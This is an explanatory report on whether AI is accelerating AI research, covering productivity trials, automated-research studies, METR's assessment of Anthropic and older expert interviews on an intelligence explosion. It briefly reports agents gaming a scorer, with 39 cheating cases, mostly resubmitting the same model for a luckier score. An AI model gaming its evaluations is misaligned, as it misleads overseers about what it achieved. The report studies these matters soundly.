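The new improver is faster with both agents, so it has become better at making improvements. But the better agent is harder to improve. In a real sequence, the old improver would take 100 hours to make the first gain and the new one would take 104 hours to make the second, so progress would slow down despite the better improver. If the second gain took 90 hours instead, progress would be speeding up.

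*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) has a similar test, "positive recursive gain", for whether the next step has become easier. It warns against measuring the time needed to reach a fixed score. An agent that already solves 60% of tasks will reach 65% sooner than one that solves 40%, simply because it starts closer. The test isn't impossibly strict, since a search procedure that organises its data as it works can pass it for several rounds.

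*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) suggests a control in which the new improver keeps its code but loses the knowledge it gathered in earlier rounds. If its advantage disappears, that advantage came mainly from stored knowledge of what worked before, not from a better way to search. A second control would give the old improver more computing power, to measure how much extra it needs to match the new one.

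The ignition test compared two improvers on one agent, with three runs each. Suppose final scores typically vary by 0.01 between runs, and the new improver really is better by 0.01. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 17 runs for each improver, or nearly 70 for all four combinations in the table. At AIDE²'s pace, a run of 50 steps takes about four days. Srikanth and colleagues considered even a smaller extension of their test too costly, but a leading laboratory could probably afford to do all the runs at once.

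## Trials of AI systems as programmers and researchers

The self-modifying programs mostly worked alone on small tasks with automatic scores, but much of the work of improving AI involves fitting new code into large shared projects, choosing what to investigate and deciding whether a result is good enough. Several groups outside the AI companies have measured how much AI helps with this kind of work.

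### Programmers with and without AI

The best-known early trial found that AI slowed programmers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, run by METR, the nonprofit that also publishes time horizons. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. With early-2025 tools, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

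METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The uncertainty ranges run from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the second, so both ranges include no effect.

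METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has seven tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and three that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 130 hours to 69, a saving of 47%. If the developer holds back the last three tasks, the measured saving falls to 10%. METR thinks the real bias is limited, since most tasks and developers weren't affected, but it also thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured. It is redesigning the study.

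Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions, which were badly wrong in the first trial. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. One likely reason is that people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an elaborate display for their data. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains in value.

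### Much more code, a little more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one business software company for 28 months. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

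AI didn't necessarily cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's change with that of coworkers in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold gain. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Developers chose when and how heavily to use AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The gain was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%), which may help explain why METR's developers, who worked on mature projects, did so badly.

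The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled the gap. The share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise, which is reassuring, but that measure would miss hidden bugs and code that is hard to maintain.

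*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI developers' own open-source projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no sign of AI involvement, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for it.

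The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether writing more code leads to more finished software. Their paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and matches those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. None of the three economists works for an AI company, but some of their data came from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

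| Measure | Output with AI, relative to without |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase. The finding about use matters less for self-improvement, because a laboratory can use a better tool as soon as it's finished, without having to find customers for it.

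### The arithmetic of partial automation

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work on a project ten times as fast. That part now takes 8% of the original time, and the other 20% takes as long as before. The whole project takes 28% of the original time, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the project would be only five times as fast.

By the same arithmetic, if writing code became 2.8 times as fast and the whole process only 1.3 times as fast, writing code must originally have taken about 36% of the time. Making that step instantaneous would speed up the whole process by only 56%.

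This explanation is incomplete because it assumes that every release needs a fixed amount of code, which would make code and releases grow at the same rate. Code grew faster than releases, so developers either put more code into each release or wrote code that they never released. Demirer and colleagues allow for this by letting code partly replace human effort at the next stage, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two inputs have equal weight and human effort stays fixed, unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%.

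AI research may be more flexible. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, considers a model with an elasticity of 1, in which making 80% of the work ten times as productive multiplies output by 10^0.8, or about 6.3, and output has no upper limit. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and now produce eight times as much of it, as Anthropic reports, their output rises 2.8-fold in this model. Kwa warns that the new code may be wordier or less useful than the old, and other METR staff disagree with the analysis. None of these calculations includes the computing power that experiments need.

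### Two research questions without a score

Faster programming would matter less if AI could do research from start to finish. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave an agent the central question of each paper and asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's answer as they would any other submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built to handle.

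The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate money for chips. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to deal with a software bug, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. In a survey beforehand, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

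The authors still rejected both papers outright, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own early ones, but dropped them after small, unconvincing tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of the run arguing that the detector it had been asked for couldn't exist. One of the graders, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

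The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness. The model found better data but made most of the same mistakes, and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

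The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which they acknowledge. More importantly, no person attempted the same questions in six days, and the original authors had months. But the agents left time and money unused, so a longer deadline alone probably wouldn't have led them to succeed.

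Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. An agent that succeeded on 30% of such questions would fail on both 49% of the time. Even a much lower rate might be useful to a laboratory. At $3,000 an attempt, if one attempt in 20 succeeded, each success would cost about $60,000 plus the chips, though someone would still have to pick out the good paper. The agents' own AI reviewer correctly accepted none of the drafts, but it never saw a good one, so it may reject everything.

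### Ten problems with a score

Agents built on the same model did much better when people had defined success in advance. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked the agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception or telling users what they want to hear. The study came largely from Anthropic, which makes Claude, so it was not an independent test.

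Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program then scored the method. The score combined three to five benchmarks, and a method got zero unless it improved all of them. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The improvements were real and not just tricks for passing the tests, since the top-scoring method on all ten problems also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

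The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight safety researchers had up to eight hours each to write down a method for one of seven problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the problems, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities, which a single trial run would have revealed. Choosing the best of many noisy scores also overstates how good the top method is. If 150 methods were equally good, random error would typically put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Some agents tried to exploit this error. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and 26 of them involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

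In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the model scored 65% on a test of good behaviour, compared with 72% for the version given Anthropic's full alignment training. The weaker model had helped to improve the stronger one's behaviour, but nobody tested whether the stronger model also became better at research.

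### How much of AI research has a score?

Opus 4.8 did the work in both main studies, so differences between models can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. In Anthropic's experiment, people had already chosen the problems and decided what would count as progress, and a bad idea wasted only half an hour. The agents in the other study had to decide what evidence would answer the question, and they had no reliable signal when they had gone wrong.

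The speed of the tests mattered as much as their clarity. If each test had taken a week instead of half an hour, five agents would have needed 30 weeks for 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to require slower tests, because some failures appear only after a model has been working for days. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that where success is hard to judge, AI research may contain systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AIs notice.

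Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended. If people continue to do that work at their present speed, the strict arithmetic again limits the overall speedup to five times if the share is 20%, but to fifty times if it is 2%. People can also turn some open questions into scored ones by building better benchmarks, and newer models may need less help with the rest. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test with more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

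## Records from laboratories that use AI to build AI

Outside trials cover only small pieces of AI research, but the companies that build the leading models can observe the whole process. Some of their records measure inputs, such as how much code AI writes, and others measure output, meaning how quickly their models improve. A laboratory could have AI write all its code and still improve its models no faster than before, so we can't judge from input figures alone whether AI is an efficient tool for improving AI.

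### How much of the work AI does

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its shared software. Engineers there merge eight times as much code as they did a few years ago. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review code instead of typing it, and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one motive for padding the count, but AI may still use more lines than a person would for the same job.

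Two other figures come closer to measuring ability. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

If Mythos Preview could speed up a real training run this much, the effect would be like having 52 times as many chips. But code that can be made 52 times as fast must have been very inefficient, and expert engineers have already worked hard on the code that trains leading models. When AlphaEvolve improved part of Gemini's training in 2025, it cut the training time by only about 1%. AlphaEvolve used older models, which may explain part of the difference. Anthropic measures every result against the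 original speed, so the test shows that newer models are better at this task, but not that one model's gains make the next model's gains easier.

Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these figures, which Anthropic released a few days after filing to go public.

Anthropic also uses its own models to rate how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. By these ratings, the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the blog thezvi, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates the trend to near full automation by the end of 2027. But the share of work Claude leads is a poor guide to the speed of research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps people with the work they lead, so the actual speedup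 could be larger, but the ratings don't measure the speedup.

Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour in mid-August. The organisation would have 4.1 times the labour its staff provide if an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one, but only 1.3 times if it were worth a tenth as much. The ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays also rises whenever OpenAI runs more agents, even if the extra ones achieve nothing.

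OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The company aims to have an automated researcher, which could set its own research questions, by March 2028. This difference matters a great deal for a fast takeoff, because Kirgis and colleagues found that agents failed mainly when they had to decide what evidence would answer a question.

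OpenAI says that writing code and running experiments are both speeding up, but warns that its figures are hard to interpret. A failure at any stage of research can hold up everything else, and the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time. OpenAI expects that computing power may also become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI is trying to automate its own research, so it expects the same obstacles as many skeptics, but it doesn't conclude that they will stop it.

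### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on output comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much AI contributed to any acceleration, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it.

Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions. METR took no payment, though according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse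 data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October.

They saw far more than any outsider had seen before. Anthropic showed them:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- records of training computing, algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI agents;
- staff numbers, counts of code, and surveys of how much AI helped each team;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

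They also held about 15 interviews. METR got most of the data it asked for, though Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. McCandlish accepts that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but says the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster.

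An outside reader therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than is comfortable. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements and uncertainty within METR's team. Even so, METR had no financial stake in the answer and could compare Anthropic's claims with the company's internal data, so its estimate deserves more weight than anything Anthropic has published about itself.

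### About twice as fast

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made about two years' progress, at the old rate, in one year.

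The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for the choice of method. When METR analysed the data in other reasonable ways, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The choice of models also makes a large difference, as the table shows. Anthropic's own estimates come from system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models.

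| Source of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |

METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

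The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which finished training between July and October and are called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in METR's report. These unreleased models make it hard to argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old pace, though according to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

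Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR acknowledges other weaknesses in the index. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in abilities that are harder to test. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The acceleration may still be real, but both weaknesses mean that the index could rise twice as fast without Anthropic's models becoming better researchers twice as fast.

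Anthropic had given a more cautious estimate in its August risk report, saying that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

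That gap matters less for the argument about takeoff than for trust in companies' reports, since nothing important changes between 1.97 and 2. The nonprofit METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by then.

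### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and stresses that this is very uncertain. If the effects add up and the overall pace is twice the old one, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase and other causes contribute 0.2. Without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2/1.2). The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, and 2.1 if it is three times the old one.

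By the central estimates, AI's own contribution is still less than a factor of two. METR's doubling and Anthropic's August statement could therefore both be correct, because the doubling includes every cause of faster progress.

METR is confident that training computing power wasn't growing faster than before, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation for the acceleration. Computing power was still growing, and this contributed to progress as it had in earlier years.

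In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd listed several other possible explanations for Mythos's strong result, which was then the only sign of an acceleration. The result might have been a fluke, or Anthropic might have been catching up after falling behind on Epoch's index. The company might have used an unusual amount of computing power on one model, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. AI might also have started to learn general skills for working independently, which would raise scores on many benchmarks at once. Or AI might have been speeding up Anthropic's research.

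METR's later evidence weakens the first few of these explanations. A fluke is less likely now that several newer models continue the trend, and faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. But METR can't easily use benchmark scores to distinguish between the last two. If a new training method teaches a general skill, scores rise quickly for a while, whether a person or an AI invented the method.

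Progress has probably accelerated before. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the original index, found that the best score on it began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models.

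The pace of AI progress therefore nearly doubled at a time when, judging by METR's early-2025 trial, AI was little help to programmers. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its baseline includes most of this earlier acceleration, and the latest acceleration is in addition to it. But the earlier acceleration shows that a near-doubling isn't by itself a sign that AI has begun to improve AI. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the latest acceleration began, and that AI's share has grown since.

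### What the staff report

METR attributes most of the speedup to AI, partly because of what Anthropic staff told it. In informal Slack polls in October, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, users of Mythos 5 had reported half that.

METR considers these polls very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing when it reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report in May. In METR's own trial, programmers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

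Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* clarifies such claims by comparing Anthropic's present situation with a hypothetical one in which nobody has help from AI, but all technical employees do four hours' work in every hour, including in meetings and when they are thinking. If AI really makes the staff four times as productive, the company should be indifferent between the two. The article calls a gain that large very unlikely.

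We can also compare the polls with the output. If AI had multiplied useful labour by 12 but the pace of progress by only 1.7, each doubling of labour would have raised the pace by about 15%. Either the staff's estimate is far too high, or extra labour does little for progress unless something else, such as computing power, grows with it. The second possibility would be good evidence for the skeptics' compute bottleneck. But the comparison is unfair in one respect: the staff rated their latest model, and most of what it helps them discover will appear in models that Anthropic hasn't trained yet.

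All of Kwa's models of the eightfold rise in code imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output, if the new code is as useful as the old.

The interviews show how AI is used more clearly than how much it helps. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI can't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important stages of training. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

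### From a faster pace to a takeoff

These findings are strong evidence that intelligence can usefully be applied to improving AI. Self-modifying programs had improved their benchmark results, but it was unclear whether such gains would matter to a leading laboratory. If METR is even roughly right, AI already helps one such laboratory produce better models sooner, and those models help produce the next ones. The size of the effect is open to doubt, but it would be hard to argue that there is none.

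Efficiency is harder to judge because it depends on the resources Anthropic used to get the extra progress. METR had figures for the company's spending on AI agents over time, but they aren't public. Doubling the pace of progress would be much less impressive if the agents used computing power that could otherwise have run twice as many experiments than if they used 1% of that power. Skeptics and believers would both learn more from the resources each gain required than from the share of code that AI writes.

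A higher pace also doesn't show that the process can sustain its own acceleration, since the speedup could stay at twofold. Cunningham and colleagues frame this question with staff and computing power held fixed. METR's data can't settle it on those terms because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

We can't even tell from one year of data what kind of acceleration this is. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and rose by 28.5 in the past year. It may have jumped once by 13.5 points and otherwise kept its old pace. The pace may have increased to 1.9 times the old one at the start of the year and stayed there. Or the pace may have climbed steadily throughout the year, from the old pace to 2.8 times that, and still be climbing. The table continues each pattern for another year.

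| Pattern | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| A single jump | 28.5 points | 15 points |
| A higher but constant pace | 28.5 points | 28.5 points |
| A steadily rising pace | 28.5 points | 55.5 points |

The second and third patterns would have differed by only about 3.4 points halfway through the first year. Epoch's uncertainty range for one model, Gemini 3 Pro, is almost seven points wide. Several models give a more precise trend than one does, but we would probably need another year of scores to tell a constant pace from a rising one.

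METR looked for limits on algorithms, data, training and computing power for experiments, and found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months. This matters because economists have had to guess about most of these limits from public data. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its present view. Anthropic also removed the detailed analysis. The finding is some evidence that the acceleration will continue, but it doesn't show that returns will stay above break-even for the many rounds that a takeoff needs.

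The present pace is also far from foom. To fit ten years of progress at the old rate into four weeks, research would have to go about 130 times as fast as it used to. If the pace doubled once a year from its present level, it would take about six years to reach that speed. It would take less time if each doubling came sooner than the last, as believers in an explosion expect, but nobody has yet measured a series of such doublings.

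Some of the disagreement about what is happening at Anthropic comes from the word "self". CNA defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems building more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention, and by that definition it hasn't begun. People still choose the goals, direct most of the work and decide which changes go into the next model. The model being improved is also usually a successor, trained from new weights on chips that other people made. One could reasonably describe this as a company using its previous product to help build a better one.

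However, where we draw the boundary of the "self" makes little difference to the speed of progress. A loop that includes people can still accelerate if each model raises the whole laboratory's output enough to make the next gain come sooner.

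## What researchers believe about an intelligence explosion

We can't tell from the measurements at Anthropic whether progress there will keep accelerating, and nobody has run a self-improvement experiment long enough to find out, so anyone forecasting a takeoff has to rely partly on judgement. AI researchers know from experience where projects get stuck, and growth models mostly leave this out. But nobody has observed a takeoff, so researchers have had no chance to learn whether they are good at predicting one.

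### Kruel's interviews

Kruel doubted that intelligence could improve itself efficiently and set out to ask hundreds of AI researchers what they thought. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the written interviews Kruel published between 2011 and 2013.

In the early interviews, Kruel asked how likely a human-level AI was to "self-modify its way up to massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, days or five years. He specified that the AI would run at human speed and have a very fast internet connection. The table gives five of the answers. Rohrer and Hayes each gave one answer for all three periods.

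| Researcher | Within hours | Within days | Within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nils Nilsson | 5% | 50% | 90% |
| Tim Finin | 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Michael Littman | Essentially zero | Essentially zero | 1% |
| Brandon Rohrer | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Pat Hayes | Zero | Zero | Zero |

Others answered in words. Peter Bentley said it wouldn't happen, while Hector Levesque thought the chances were good. After Kruel reworded the question, answers still ranged from 0.00% (Monica Anderson) to "near certainty" (Richard Loosemore, provided the AI's builders didn't use "dumb techniques").

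The high answers are weaker support for a fast takeoff than they seem. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, answered 90%, but he said he measured superhuman intelligence by his own "employment test", which an AI passes if it can do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. An AI could pass without being far beyond anyone, so his answer is compatible with a slow takeoff. Levesque reasoned that a human-level AI ought to learn what people know more quickly than people do. But being well informed wouldn't necessarily make it good at designing AI. Loosemore expected AI to surpass people almost at once, because its builders could at least run it on faster hardware. But a faster AI isn't necessarily better at finding improvements.

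The low answers aren't much firmer. Rohrer called his own numbers "wild-ass guesses", and Finin gave no reasons for his.

### Their reasons

Littman explained his answer in *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*. He didn't think introspection, even superhuman introspection, could "turbocharge" intelligence, because an intelligent system has to try things in the world and see what works. It can use a simulation to propose solutions, but it has to test them in the world to find out whether they are good enough. He gave the five-year period a 1% probability because it would at least leave time for some experiments.

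One reader replied that a dangerous machine would only have to be good at physics and engineering, and might work out most of the physics from very little data. Another answered that it would still need to know which chemicals and microorganisms were around it. For self-improvement, Littman's argument is strongest against a takeoff within hours or days, since the most important tests may require long training runs. Five years is enough time for many such runs, so his argument doesn't justify an estimate as low as 1% for that period.

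J. Storrs Hall, who had earlier argued that takeoff would need a whole community of AIs, also thought experiments were the bottleneck. In Kruel's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, he said that research was mostly "resource-limited rather than smarts-limited". But he thought the chance of a takeoff depended on the price of computing when the process began. In 1970 all the world's computers together might just have been able to run one human-equivalent program, but that program could not have improved itself to a superhuman level. By 2050, he expected, such self-improvement would probably be trivial. Kruel's question didn't give a starting date, so Hall's answer can't be reduced to a single probability.

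Kevin Korb thought the likelihood of an intelligence explosion depended on how people built the first human-level AI. If they copied a human brain in fine detail, he put the chance of rapid self-improvement at about zero, presumably because they could make the copy without understanding how it worked. If they built it through better designs, he expected a singularity to follow, though he found its speed hard to guess.

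William Uther asked why there had been no "research lab singularity". A laboratory with 50 researchers is arguably more intelligent than any one person, so it should be able to design a better laboratory, which could then design an even better one. Uther meant this as a question to think about, and added that perhaps such a process was already under way. One answer is that a laboratory can't copy its best researchers or redesign their brains, and has to pay for every new one it hires. An AI laboratory can copy and redesign its AI researchers, but each extra copy still needs computing power.

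Laurent Orseau expected relatively slow progress. He compared the task to improving an exact computer copy of a human brain, and argued that if there were an easy way to improve the software, natural selection would probably have found it. This is a reason to expect few easy gains from small changes to the brain's design, but it applies less to changes that evolution couldn't make. Orseau mentioned copying and extra memory as possible exceptions.

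Hayes objected that learning makes a system better informed but not more intelligent, and that nobody had demonstrated useful self-modification. Researchers have since demonstrated it, but nobody has yet shown that self-modifying programs get steadily better at improving themselves.

Paul Cohen thought the first step, building a machine that understands what it reads, was the hardest. He was "quite sure" that such a machine would become "vastly more generative than humans" within days, weeks or months. Language models have been able to answer questions about almost any text for several years. They produce more text than people do, but they didn't become vastly better researchers within months. Either they don't understand texts in the way Cohen meant, or he was wrong about how much would follow from reading. His prediction isn't precise enough to tell which.

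### Did they answer the same question?

Several researchers rejected the phrase "human-level". Hayes thought it was a mistake to put intelligence on a single scale, since machines were already superhuman in some ways and far below people in others. Uther answered that a system with human-level intelligence would surely behave like a human, and said that he had had an internet connection for years without becoming superhuman.

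Kruel later asked about an AI with professional human-level competence in fields such as science and programming. Uther answered a similar question and was less dismissive than before, saying that a huge improvement might be impossible because people might already be nearly as good at solving problems as their resources allow. One reader thought that dropping "human-level" had improved the answers a lot. But different people answered the later questions, so the wording may not be the only reason the answers were better.

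Kruel's question could also be read as asking either for the chance that such an AI would exist and then improve itself, or for the chance that it would improve itself if it existed. A researcher who gave such an AI a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 50% chance of rapid self-improvement if it did, could answer 10% or 50%. Kruel's notation made clear that he meant the second reading, but some people answered as if he had asked about the near future. David Plaisted, for example, said that "right now" it seemed like a far-out possibility. A reader suggested asking about the assumption and its consequences separately, which would have removed the ambiguity.

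### Who replied

Kruel defended his questions as neutral and had twice asked readers of the forum LessWrong to help refine them. But people could tell from the invitation what the series was about. According to *Interview series on risks from AI*, his emails had the subject line "Questions regarding possible risks from artificial intelligence" and named LessWrong as the place where he would publish the answers. Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, suspected that Ray Kurzweil's books had influenced the questions and refused to estimate the chance of a scenario he called "sci-fi".

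Many people refused to answer. One considered speculation about AI a waste of time. Another didn't feel well enough informed to give firm opinions publicly, but might have been "more forthcoming" in a bar. A third worked for a company whose policies prohibited taking part. We can't tell which way these refusals distort the results, because some people may not bother to reply if they find the idea ridiculous, while others may take it seriously but not want to say so under their own names.

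Some of Kruel's readers suspected that experts doubted self-improvement because they didn't know about theoretical designs such as AIXI and the Gödel machine. This may be true of some experts, but not all. Uther knew some approximations of AIXI well and concluded from them that "AI is HARD". Hayes also knew the field, and considered it irrelevant to practical work.

Large surveys reduce some of these problems. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, asking among other things about the pace of progress. If half of a random sample that size agreed with a claim, the sampling error would be about two percentage points. It would be about 22 points for a sample of 20, which is roughly the number of people whose answers to Kruel I have drawn on. The survey, also described in AI Impacts'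 *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), used almost the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 editions, so a change in the answers is less likely to come from a change in wording.

But a large sample only shows more accurately what researchers believe. If most of them share the same mistaken assumption, asking thousands more won't correct it. Publishing good papers on machine learning also doesn't make someone an expert on how research speeds up when research labour becomes cheaper. That is closer to a question for economists.

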